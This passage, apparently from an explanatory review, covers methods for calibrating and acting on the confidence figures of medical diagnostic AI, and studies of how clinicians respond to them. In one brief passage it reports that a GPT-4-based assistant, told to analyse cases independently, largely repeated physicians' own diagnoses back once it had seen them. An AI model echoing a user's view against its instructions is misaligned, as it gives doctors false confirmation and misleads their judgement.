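The developer tries different values of T on cases that the network was not trained on, and keeps the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy. A T above 1 moves every figure towards 50 percent, and a T below 1 does the opposite. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, the developer divides all the raw outputs by the same T, so the most probable diagnosis does not change.

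A figure of 97 percent comes from a raw output of about 3.48. Dividing that output by a temperature of 2 gives 1.74, which corresponds to 85 percent. This is the correct figure for the system described earlier, which was right in 85 percent of its "97 percent" answers. But that system was also right in 70 percent of its "70 percent" answers, and the same temperature lowers those figures to 60 percent. A single temperature cannot correct the high figures without also changing the ones that were already accurate.

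Platt scaling uses two numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × z)))

A regression on past cases finds a and b. The same kind of regression gives the calibration intercept and slope, but here the result is used to adjust the confidence figures. For the 100 answers in the example, a = 0.56 and b = 0.34 correct both groups.

| Original figure | Share of answers right | After temperature scaling (T = 2) | After Platt scaling |
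|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (60 answers) | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 70% (40 answers) | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| ECE: 0.072 | | 0.038 | 0 |

The perfect result for Platt scaling is partly an artefact of having only two groups, which its two adjustable numbers, a and b, can always match. Real systems give many different confidence figures, and there may be no values of a and b that fit them all.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original figure never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose answers at 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent were right in 55, 75, 65 and 88 percent of cases, with equal numbers of answers at each level. The 80 percent group did worse than the 70 percent group, so the method merges them and gives both a figure of 70 percent. The other two groups get 55 and 88 percent. Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising curve, but it also fits chance variation, so it needs more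 cases than Platt scaling.

Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the rate observed in that bin. In *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Only 3 percent of the patients died in hospital, so the researchers had rebalanced the training data, which tends to inflate predicted risks.

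These corrections can work very well on average. Byun and colleagues, who found overconfidence in all eight of their models, tested the corrections on the same medical-image questions. For open-ended questions, the verbalised confidence of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.419. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.042 and isotonic regression to 0.035, a much larger improvement than any change of prompt achieved. The ECE slightly overstates the improvement, though. The remaining error was about 0.10 when the researchers used bins with equal numbers of answers.

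Recalibration did not help the models separate right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling keep the confidence figures in the same order, so a wrong answer that started at 97 percent still ranks above a right one that started at 70 percent. On closed questions, the AUROC of InternVL3-8B's verbalised confidence was 0.522 both before and after Platt scaling.

Changing the order in which confidence figures rank answers requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a signal of whether an answer is grounded in the image. Detectors can obtain this signal by altering the image and comparing the model's outputs. Adding it raised the AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by more on open-ended questions.

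### Recalibration on a hospital's own patients

A vendor fits its correction to its own patients, so a hospital may need a separate one. If only the prevalence differs, the hospital can correct the figures by adding one constant to the logarithm of the odds. For the program described earlier, calibrated where 30 percent of patients are ill and then used where 3 percent are, the constant is −2.63. Adding it lowers a confidence figure of 97 percent to 70 percent, the true chance in the second hospital. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the constant would be the calibration intercept of 0.81.

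When a disease is rare, the precision of this constant depends mainly on how many of the hospital's patients have it. With 25 cancers, the corrected odds could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, using a 95 percent margin of error. With 100 cancers, the factor falls to about 1.2, but finding that many in breast screening takes roughly 16,700 mammograms. Platt scaling also estimates a slope, and isotonic regression estimates a whole curve, so both need more cancer cases.

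The hospital also needs separate cases to check the correction, since any correction looks good on the cases that produced it. It has to repeat the work when the vendor updates the software or when the scanners or patients change.

### Several models or repeated answers

An ensemble is a group of models that a developer trains for the same task, each from a different random starting point or sample of the data. The system averages their outputs. If five networks put the probability of a pneumothorax at 99, 98, 97, 60 and 40 percent, the average is 79 percent, whereas the first network alone would have displayed 99. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* also describes test-time augmentation, which takes less computation because one network processes several slightly altered copies of the same image.

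An ensemble shows uncertainty only where its members disagree. In Barreñada and colleagues' experiment with ovarian tumour models, the estimates for one patient differed far less when only the random sample of training patients varied than when the hospital and the modelling choices varied too. A developer who trains an ensemble by one method on one hospital's data will see a spread closer to the smaller one.

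Repeated answers from one chatbot have the same weakness, because they all come from the same training. Byun and colleagues found overconfidence in figures that were already based on agreement between such answers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. The basic procedure below uses an error rate of 5 percent and 1,000 past cases.

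1. Take 1,000 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model considered the correct diagnosis unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and use the 951st smallest as the cut-off. The position is (1,000 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.95, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and list every diagnosis for which the result is at or below the cut-off.

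If the cut-off is 0.92, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8 percent. If the model gives a patient 97 percent for pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives 50 percent for pneumonia, 35 for heart failure, 10 for a blood clot in the lung and 5 for a collapsed lung, the list contains the first three, and the doctor can see that the prediction is uncertain.

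The guarantee requires only that the new patient and the 1,000 past patients are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 1,001 cases is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. In 951 of those places the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the list includes the correct diagnosis at least 95 percent of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

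The 95 percent guarantee is an average over patients. If 90 percent of patients have common presentations and their lists are right 98 percent of the time, the lists for the other 10 percent could be right only 68 percent of the time and the average would still be 95. Accuracy also may not be 95 percent among patients whose list has only one diagnosis, although a doctor might easily read the guarantee that way. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past cases a hospital could have drawn. With any one set of 1,000, the true rate will usually be between 93.6 and 96.3 percent.

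A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group of patients, but each group needs its own past cases. For a 5 percent error rate, the method needs at least 19 cases to set a cut-off, and many more to make it stable. If the patients or equipment change, new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the error rate is no longer guaranteed.

### Deferral

In deferral, the system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a clinician. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them.

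MedJev, a small model from November 2026, illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and the number of cases a system answers. It takes medical images, a question and a list of candidate answers, and gives each answer a probability without writing any text. In *MedJev*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 36,286 questions. It got 62 percent right overall, and 93 percent right among the 14 percent of questions where it was most confident. If a clinic accepted only those most confident answers on the same set of questions, it would get about 5,200 answers, about 380 of them wrong, and would send the other 31,000 or so cases to clinicians.

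The model's expected calibration error was 0.062, so its confidence figures were fairly well calibrated. But 92 percent of the questions are about figures in the biomedical literature, and every question comes with a list that contains the right answer. The model's accuracy on a clinic's own cases could be quite different.

#### Setting the threshold

A confidence threshold chosen on past cases may not limit errors on new ones. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested five open-weight models and nine ways of estimating confidence on three sets of questions about medical images. When they picked the lowest threshold that had kept errors to 20 percent on labelled questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20 percent in 409 of 778 tests. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, also failed often.

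They then used Learn-then-Test, a method related to conformal prediction. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each of 100 possible thresholds, allowing for chance, and accepts a threshold only if that bound is low enough. With the resulting thresholds, the error rate exceeded the 20 percent limit in just 1 of 210 tests. But Learn-then-Test often finds no acceptable threshold. With a 5 percent limit, it found none in any of 462 combinations of model, method and number of labels.

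The difficulty is partly statistical. To be 95 percent sure that accepted answers are right at least 97 percent of the time, a hospital needs 99 accepted cases with no mistakes, even if it tests only one threshold. Models that get a third of all questions wrong rarely have an error-free group that large among their most confident answers.

More labels helped at looser limits. With 1,000 labelled questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could use half to retrain a confidence estimator and half to set the threshold. At a 20 percent limit, this let InternVL3.5-14B answer 70 percent of the questions without review. With only 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 5 percent of the questions under the same split, but 49 percent if all the labels were used to set the threshold. The guarantee applies to the average error among accepted answers, not to any single answer.

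#### Stated confidence as the signal

Deferral works only if confidence is lower for wrong answers. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold kept errors to 5 percent for any model, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. When 10 percent errors were allowed, Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers on 24 percent of the slices, and every other model on at most 2.5 percent.

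Gemma's stated confidence averaged 97 percent when it answered "tumour" and about 91 percent when it answered "no tumour", and each average was the same for right and wrong answers. Temperature scaling would change these numbers but not their order, so it could not improve deferral.

Because the figure mostly indicates which answer the model gave, its usefulness depends on the mix of patients. In this sample, where 70 percent of the slices were abnormal, 17 percent of Gemma's "tumour" answers were wrong. If only 10 percent of the slices were abnormal, 81 percent of those answers would be wrong. Testing on healthy people can also be misleading. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5 percent limit on healthy volunteers without deferring any slices, but it missed 58 percent of the abnormal slices from patients.

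Experts drew the outlines behind the reference labels using several types of scan, and some abnormalities may not be visible on a single slice. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for four models, using only large abnormalities and slices well away from any marked area. Again, no threshold met the 5 percent limit.

#### CoDoC and later systems

A fixed threshold does not account for whether the clinician would do any better than the machine. Researchers have tried to train systems that learn when to defer to a clinician. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, found that adding a measure of uncertainty made such a system more selective. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it deferred 36 percent of patients instead of 69 percent, with the same F1 score, which combines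 sensitivity and positive predictive value.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, can be added to an existing diagnostic program. It learns from past cases, using the program's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It then uses the program's result at scores where the program tends to be more accurate than the clinician, and leaves the rest to the clinician. On a set of past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers. It would also have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial programs.

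Google DeepMind described these settings as hypothetical, and CoDoC did not direct any patient's care in the tests. Later researchers took up the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a liver fibrosis study that cites CoDoC, reports that its system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 percent. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a language model that estimates whether a lung nodule is malignant and passes doubtful cases to a specialist image classifier instead of a doctor.

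The best evidence from real screening is for a simpler arrangement, in which a radiologist reads every mammogram and the AI score determines whether a second radiologist does too. *TRUST* (2026) cites the randomised MASAI trial, where this form of AI triage reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent without lowering the rate of cancer detection. The trial supports using scores to allocate radiologists' time, but it did not test letting the software answer alone.

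Deferral can also change which mistakes clinicians make. In an experiment with simulated patients, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful AI predictions led clinicians to leave more conditions untreated.

### Images unlike the training data

A network trained to recognize five chest diseases will give probabilities for those five even when given a knee X-ray. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such images before the doctor sees an answer. One method compares the network's internal features for the new image with those for its training images, and flags the image if the two differ too much. Ensembles and test-time augmentation can also help, because their outputs often vary more on unfamiliar images.

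*Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* explains that if a method could reliably flag cases outside a model's scope, staff would have to review only a small number by hand. But the detector needs its own cut-off. If it flagged 5 percent of ordinary images and 90 percent of unsuitable ones, and 1 image in 100 was unsuitable, only about 15 percent of its flags would be justified. As described earlier, such detectors also tend to miss slight changes in how a scanner produces its images, which may be enough to make a confidence figure wrong.

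Ordinary confidence estimates are a poor substitute for checking whether an answer depends on the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced medical images with unrelated everyday photographs and examined the answers that stayed the same. These answers were less accurate than the others, but only one of the nine confidence estimators gave them significantly lower figures, and the difference was 1.4 percentage points.

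### Methods for language models

During a consultation, a model may be asked for a diagnosis before it has enough information. Ren and colleagues compared 27 confidence methods as cases unfolded and developed an alternative called MedConf. The model first proposes a diagnosis and retrieves medical literature about it. It uses this literature to list the expected symptoms, weighted by importance. Based on what the patient has said, it then marks each symptom as present, missing or contradicted. The weighted total is the confidence figure.

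If a patient's only known symptom is a fever, a diagnosis of flu would get a low figure because most of the expected symptoms are missing. The figure would rise as the patient confirmed them. On synthetic consultations with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average for the 27 methods. That average includes some weak methods, but MedConf also did best overall across the two models and three datasets. It could still give too low a figure to a correct diagnosis when the patient's symptoms are unusual.

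#### Prompts

Changing the prompt is easier but achieves less. Du and colleagues told four small models that they would be punished for confident mistakes, challenged their answers, and had a second language model reassess the confidence. The whole procedure reduced the ECE by about 40 percent on average, to between 0.14 and 0.26. The threat alone raised the average ECE of three of the four models. Even after the full procedure, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59, so the confidence figures were still poor at identifying mistakes.

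Allowing a model to abstain also does not reliably make it do so, as the RadLE results showed. In the brain MRI study, the researchers counted "unsure" as a deferral, but all eight models gave a definite answer for more than 99 percent of the slices. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites two other medical studies from 2026 in which a model's accuracy barely predicted how readily it would abstain.

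#### Training

Developers can instead reward a model for stating the right confidence. One method, known as RLCR, gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = y − (stated confidence − y)²

A model can be given 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence, expressed from 0 to 1. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right then scores 0.22 on average if it states 97 percent, and 0.36 if it states 60 percent. The usual scoring ignores confidence and would give it an average of 0.60 in both cases.

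Rewarding a model for accurate confidence figures does not guarantee that it will produce them. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) compares several training methods that use such rewards on medical image questions. A Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters, trained with RLCR, still had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.2 on every benchmark.

Tang and Chen trained a model, OmniMed-Jev, to assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing its answer as text. Training adjusts those probabilities directly. They compared it with a model that had the same starting point and training images but gave written answers. OmniMed-Jev had an ECE of 0.08 in classifying images, compared with 0.26 for the text model, and 0.01 in identifying findings on chest X-rays, compared with 0.30. The two models were about equally accurate on both tasks.

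The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers had to reconstruct the text model's probability for each option from its token probabilities, and OmniMed-Jev received more detailed feedback in training. The test images also came from the same sources as the training images. Zhang and colleagues then ran OmniMed-Jev on clinical cases with five possible diagnoses, showing it only the first image of each case. It was right 22 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. They did not report whether its confidence fell to match.

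### A shortcut in the calibration data

All these methods learn from past cases, so they can fail if those cases contain the same shortcut as the training data. For example, the imaginary model that recognises only chest drains gives patients with a drain a 97 percent chance of pneumothorax and all the others 1 percent, including ten who have an untreated pneumothorax.

Recalibration would not change the confidence figures, because they already match the results. The networks in an ensemble would agree with one another if they had all learned to look for drains. A detector of unfamiliar images would not flag an X-ray without a drain, since nine out of ten X-rays in the collection have none.

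Conformal prediction with a 5 percent error rate would set the cut-off at 0.03. Every patient without a drain would get a one-entry list, "no pneumothorax". The lists would be right for 98.7 percent of patients but wrong for all ten with an untreated pneumothorax. Deferral could even make matters worse. With a threshold of 98 percent, the system would send only the patients with drains to a clinician, who could see the drains anyway, and the system would answer for everyone else.

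Real models that rely partly on shortcuts show a milder version of this problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines five datasets in which models rely on misleading correlations, such as the link between pleural effusion and medical devices visible on the X-ray. Letting the models abstain when their confidence was low mostly helped the groups for which they were already more accurate.

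Finding the fault still takes the separate test of patients with and without drains described earlier. The imaginary model is wrong about only 13 of its 1,000 patients: the ten with an untreated pneumothorax and three with a drain but no pneumothorax. That is 1.3 percent, well within the 5 percent that the conformal guarantee allows.

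## What do clinicians do when they are shown a confidence figure?

Most diagnostic programs leave the final decision to a clinician, who can reject a wrong answer even if it comes with a confidence figure of 97 percent. But clinicians can also accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, or keep their own wrong answer when the machine is right, which researchers call conservatism bias or self-anchoring bias.

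Several of the most detailed experiments on confidence figures used members of the public, and their results may not apply to clinicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people in which an AI's fluent explanations had much less influence on those with more clinical training.

### Experiments with the public

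In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. For eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. For seven, the labels were reversed, and for the other five, the advice was labelled medium confidence.

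Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels matched the advice and by 2 points when they were reversed. Most participants who started with the right answer kept it even when the wrong advice had high confidence, but some were persuaded. Their odds of giving up the right answer rather than keeping it were 0.46 when the wrong advice had high confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence.

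Showing low confidence in correct advice did more harm. Among participants who started with a wrong answer, the odds of keeping it rather than correcting it were 0.54 when the correct advice was shown with high confidence and 6.3 when it was shown with low confidence. An underconfident system can therefore lead people to reject most of its good advice. But each puzzle always came with the same advice and confidence label, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of these results.

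Calibrated figures may not be enough to change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people a forecast of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. A second experiment concerned loans. Recalibrating the forecasts was not sufficient to bring decisions into line with them. Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers also corrected for prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

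felt probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With the researchers' value of 0.71 for γ, a stated 97 percent feels like about 90 percent, and a stated 3 percent feels like about 8. The correction exaggerates the displayed figures to compensate. This seems a poor idea for diagnosis, because a doctor who took the exaggerated figure literally, or used it in a calculation, would be using the wrong number. Following a forecast more closely also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

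### Learning from feedback

People can learn to correct for a biased confidence figure. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 members of the public to judge whether an AI's answers were right. Each person saw 50 answers, half of them wrong on average, and the confidence figure was the only useful clue. After each judgement, they found out whether they had been correct.

| The AI's confidence figures | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
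|---|---|---|
| Mostly above 50% when right, below 50% when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Participants coped well with figures that were too high or too low, but 44 percent of those who saw reversed figures failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups.

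Li and Steyvers modelled a person's belief with the same kind of equation as the calibration intercept and slope:

log(believed odds that the AI is right) = b + w × log(odds stated by the AI)

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) and the person's belief that the AI was right. For someone who fully believes a figure of 97 percent, that difference is 0.97 after an error but only 0.03 after a right answer, so each error changes b and w much more than each right answer does.

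Clinics rarely provide feedback like this. A participant saw about 25 errors in a session of roughly nine minutes. If a system is right in 85 percent of the cases where it reports 97 percent confidence, a doctor would need to learn the outcomes of about 167 such cases to see 25 errors. A biopsy result may arrive weeks later, or go to another doctor. Feedback is also selective, because a positive finding usually leads to more tests, while a patient whose disease was missed may go home and later go to a different hospital. Doctors are unlikely to learn a system's bias unless their hospital collects the outcomes and reports them back.

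### Probabilities for each diagnosis

An early experiment with clinicians shows both the value and the danger of confidence figures. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, nearly all of them dermatologists, dermatology trainees or general practitioners. The participants diagnosed pictures of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with a neural network's help, choosing from seven diagnoses.

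When the participants saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent. Their accuracy did not improve when they saw only a single percentage for malignancy. That figure could help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it does not show which of the seven diagnoses is most likely.

Participants were more likely to change their minds when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. The least experienced changed 26 percent of their diagnoses, and the experts changed 15 percent. The researchers treated a quick answer as a sign of confidence, and by that measure experts benefited only when they were unsure.

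The researchers then tested faulty advice by rearranging the network's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever the network had favoured the right one. The 155 participants had a median gain in accuracy of 9.5 percent with the normal figures and a median loss of 6.3 percent with the rearranged ones. Experts also lost accuracy. The rearranged probabilities looked as convincing as the originals, so participants could detect the error only from their own reading of the picture.

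*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a newer model and 41 clinicians. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 69 to 80 percent, and the least skilled gained the most. The model alone scored 81 percent, so the clinicians came close to its accuracy but did not exceed it.

Radiologists gained much less from AI in a larger dataset. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed 227 radiologists who estimated the probability of up to 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. They agreed with an expert panel 90.1 percent of the time without AI and 90.6 percent with it.

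The radiologists' own calibration may affect how much they gain from AI. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence and accuracy without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from AI, by about 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation. This is plausible, since a doctor who knows when their own diagnosis is doubtful would also know when to take advice. But it is only an association, and it was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration with a ten-bin ECE.

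### Overall accuracy and similar cases

In a controlled study of 272 participants, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, as vendors often do, did not improve participants' decisions. They made better decisions when shown how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

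Results from similar cases can help a doctor decide which answers to accept and which to question, but overall accuracy can't, because it is the same for every patient. Results from similar cases also offer some support for Bernstein and colleagues' untested proposal to display past error rates next to each score, although that proposal groups patients by score rather than by similarity. Both approaches are weakest for unusual patients, because a hospital has few past cases like theirs.

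Asking doctors to consider whether the AI is right does not seem to help if they have no new information. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 doctors at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan 20 written cases. Each case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, without confidence figures, and half of the lists contained the right one. Ten of the doctors were asked whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list. They diagnosed 41.5 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 46 percent for the ten who were not asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

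When the right diagnosis was on the list, the physicians recognised this in 87 of 100 judgements, but when it was missing, they noticed in only 36 of 100. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the question, but it shows that it is hard to notice when a plausible list lacks the right answer.

A randomised trial got better results with case-specific warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings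 from three language models of different families.

The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, but Gurney and colleagues' results suggest that the rating for each case accounted for most of the difference, since the benchmark figure was the same throughout.

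The rating also differs from an ordinary confidence figure because it comes from other models, which helps only if those models do not make the same mistake. Other models may catch errors that researchers plant in a recommendation more easily than errors that arise naturally, which several models may share. A hospital's system would also presumably be wrong less than half the time, so its doctors would have fewer errors to catch and more good advice that a false warning could lead them to reject.

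### An AI that becomes less reliable

Doctors may also fail to notice when a system stops working properly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All 48 read beforehand that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

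The AI was right on 90 percent of the recordings in the first block of ten, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound did not match the recording either. The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, this means that participants disagreed with it 58 percent of the time.

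Half of the participants classified each sound on their own before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so participants could still do the task, and the bad advice made their final answers worse. But their confidence in their first answers did fall. The researchers tentatively suggest that the stated 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

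Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so. A sudden fall to zero is unlikely in a clinic, but a smaller decline would be harder to notice. The participants also had no access to the patient or to other test results, which might have exposed some of the errors. A hospital that tracks results across many patients can detect a decline more easily than a doctor who sees one case at a time.

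### Who should give the first opinion?

One proposed safeguard is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but this did not help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, participants who answered first were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 American physicians on written cases, with either the AI or the physician assessing the case first. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's and point out disagreements. Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when they went first. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

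Both groups did better than the 75 percent that physicians scored with ordinary resources such as medical websites. That baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case a second time.

Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The group that saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on this part of the test than the other group, so there was no sign that an early AI opinion made decisions worse overall.

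The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen the physician's answers, but only 3 percent of the time when it went first, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently. A physician who describes a diagnosis to a chatbot and gets the same one back may take this as confirmation, although the chatbot may just have repeated it.

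*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026), an essay by an academic physician, makes this point and suggests avoiding the problem by having the doctor and the AI each record an opinion before either sees the other's. This keeps the AI's opinion independent, but as the heart-sound experiment shows, a doctor may still abandon a good first opinion.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

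In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) conclude that automation bias is not the main problem, although the studies so far might suggest that it is. They pooled six experiments with 314 medical professionals who examined knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images. Participants made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The experiments concern AI advice in general, not confidence figures specifically.

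The professionals changed their answer 28 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them. When they were right and the AI was wrong, the odds of changing their answer were about 0.2 times the odds of keeping it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, the odds of keeping their answer were about twice the odds of changing it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled analysis, although the paper's abstract gives 2.

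Cabitza and colleagues classify only 28 percent of the decisions as "appropriate reliance", which sounds worse than it is. When a professional and the AI were both right from the start, the decision counted as appropriate only if the professional became more confident, so a doctor who was already certain and correct would lower the percentage.

The spinal X-ray experiment was an exception, because professionals were more likely to accept correct advice than reject it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, also found evidence of both problems. Ten studies described over-reliance or related biases, while others reported that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a system make a mistake.

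Whether doctors lose more correct diagnoses by ignoring the AI when it is right or by following it when it is wrong depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly without help, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctor's. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, there are 180 patients for whom only the AI is right and 80 for whom only the doctor is. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, those numbers become 120 and 320.

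| What the doctor does when the AI is right and the doctor wrong, or the reverse | Correct diagnoses, AI right 90% of the time | Correct diagnoses, AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own diagnosis | 800 | 800 |
| Switches in 28% of cases, regardless of who is right | 828 | 744 |
| Always switches | 900 | 600 |

A stubborn doctor loses up to 100 correct diagnoses with the better AI, while a compliant doctor loses 200 with the worse one. A system can move from the first column to the second when its patients or equipment change, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that a doctor may not notice. The mistakes may also differ in severity, since rejecting a correct sepsis warning can be far more harmful than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

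A good confidence figure would help the doctor switch more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong. With the 90 percent accurate AI, a doctor who switched in 80 percent of the cases where only the AI was right, and in 20 percent of those where only the doctor was right, would make 928 correct diagnoses, more than either would make alone. But the figure has to separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and the figures from many of the language models described earlier do this poorly.

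### An override rate of 1.7 percent

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello et al., 2025) reports an override rate of 1.7 percent for diagnoses with a stated confidence of 90 to 99 percent, and 99.3 percent for those with a stated confidence of 70 to 79 percent. The paper interprets these results as evidence about clinicians' trust, but no clinician accepted or rejected a diagnosis in the study.

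The researchers had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write diagnoses for 6,689 past cardiovascular cases. A formula then decided whether to count each diagnosis as accepted or overridden. It combined the model's verbalised confidence, the similarity of its diagnosis to the one in the hospital's records, and the length of the text. The weights and the passing score depended on how the model rated the clarity of its own reasoning. At the highest rating, the formula was:

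score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

A diagnosis passed if it scored at least 0.55. The researchers converted confidence to a scale from 0.5 to 1, and gave any diagnosis between 30 and 100 characters long the maximum of 1 for length. A diagnosis of that length with maximum confidence therefore scored 0.70 before similarity was counted, so it could pass even if it had almost nothing in common with the recorded diagnosis.

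The override rate is thus low at high confidence largely because the formula favors high confidence. The overall override rate fell from 88 to 33 percent as the researchers adjusted the formula's settings, so the fall does not show that any doctor came to trust the model more. Yu and colleagues say they plan to compare the results with real physicians' overrides. The formula would have to be changed for use with a new patient, because it needs the recorded diagnosis to calculate similarity.

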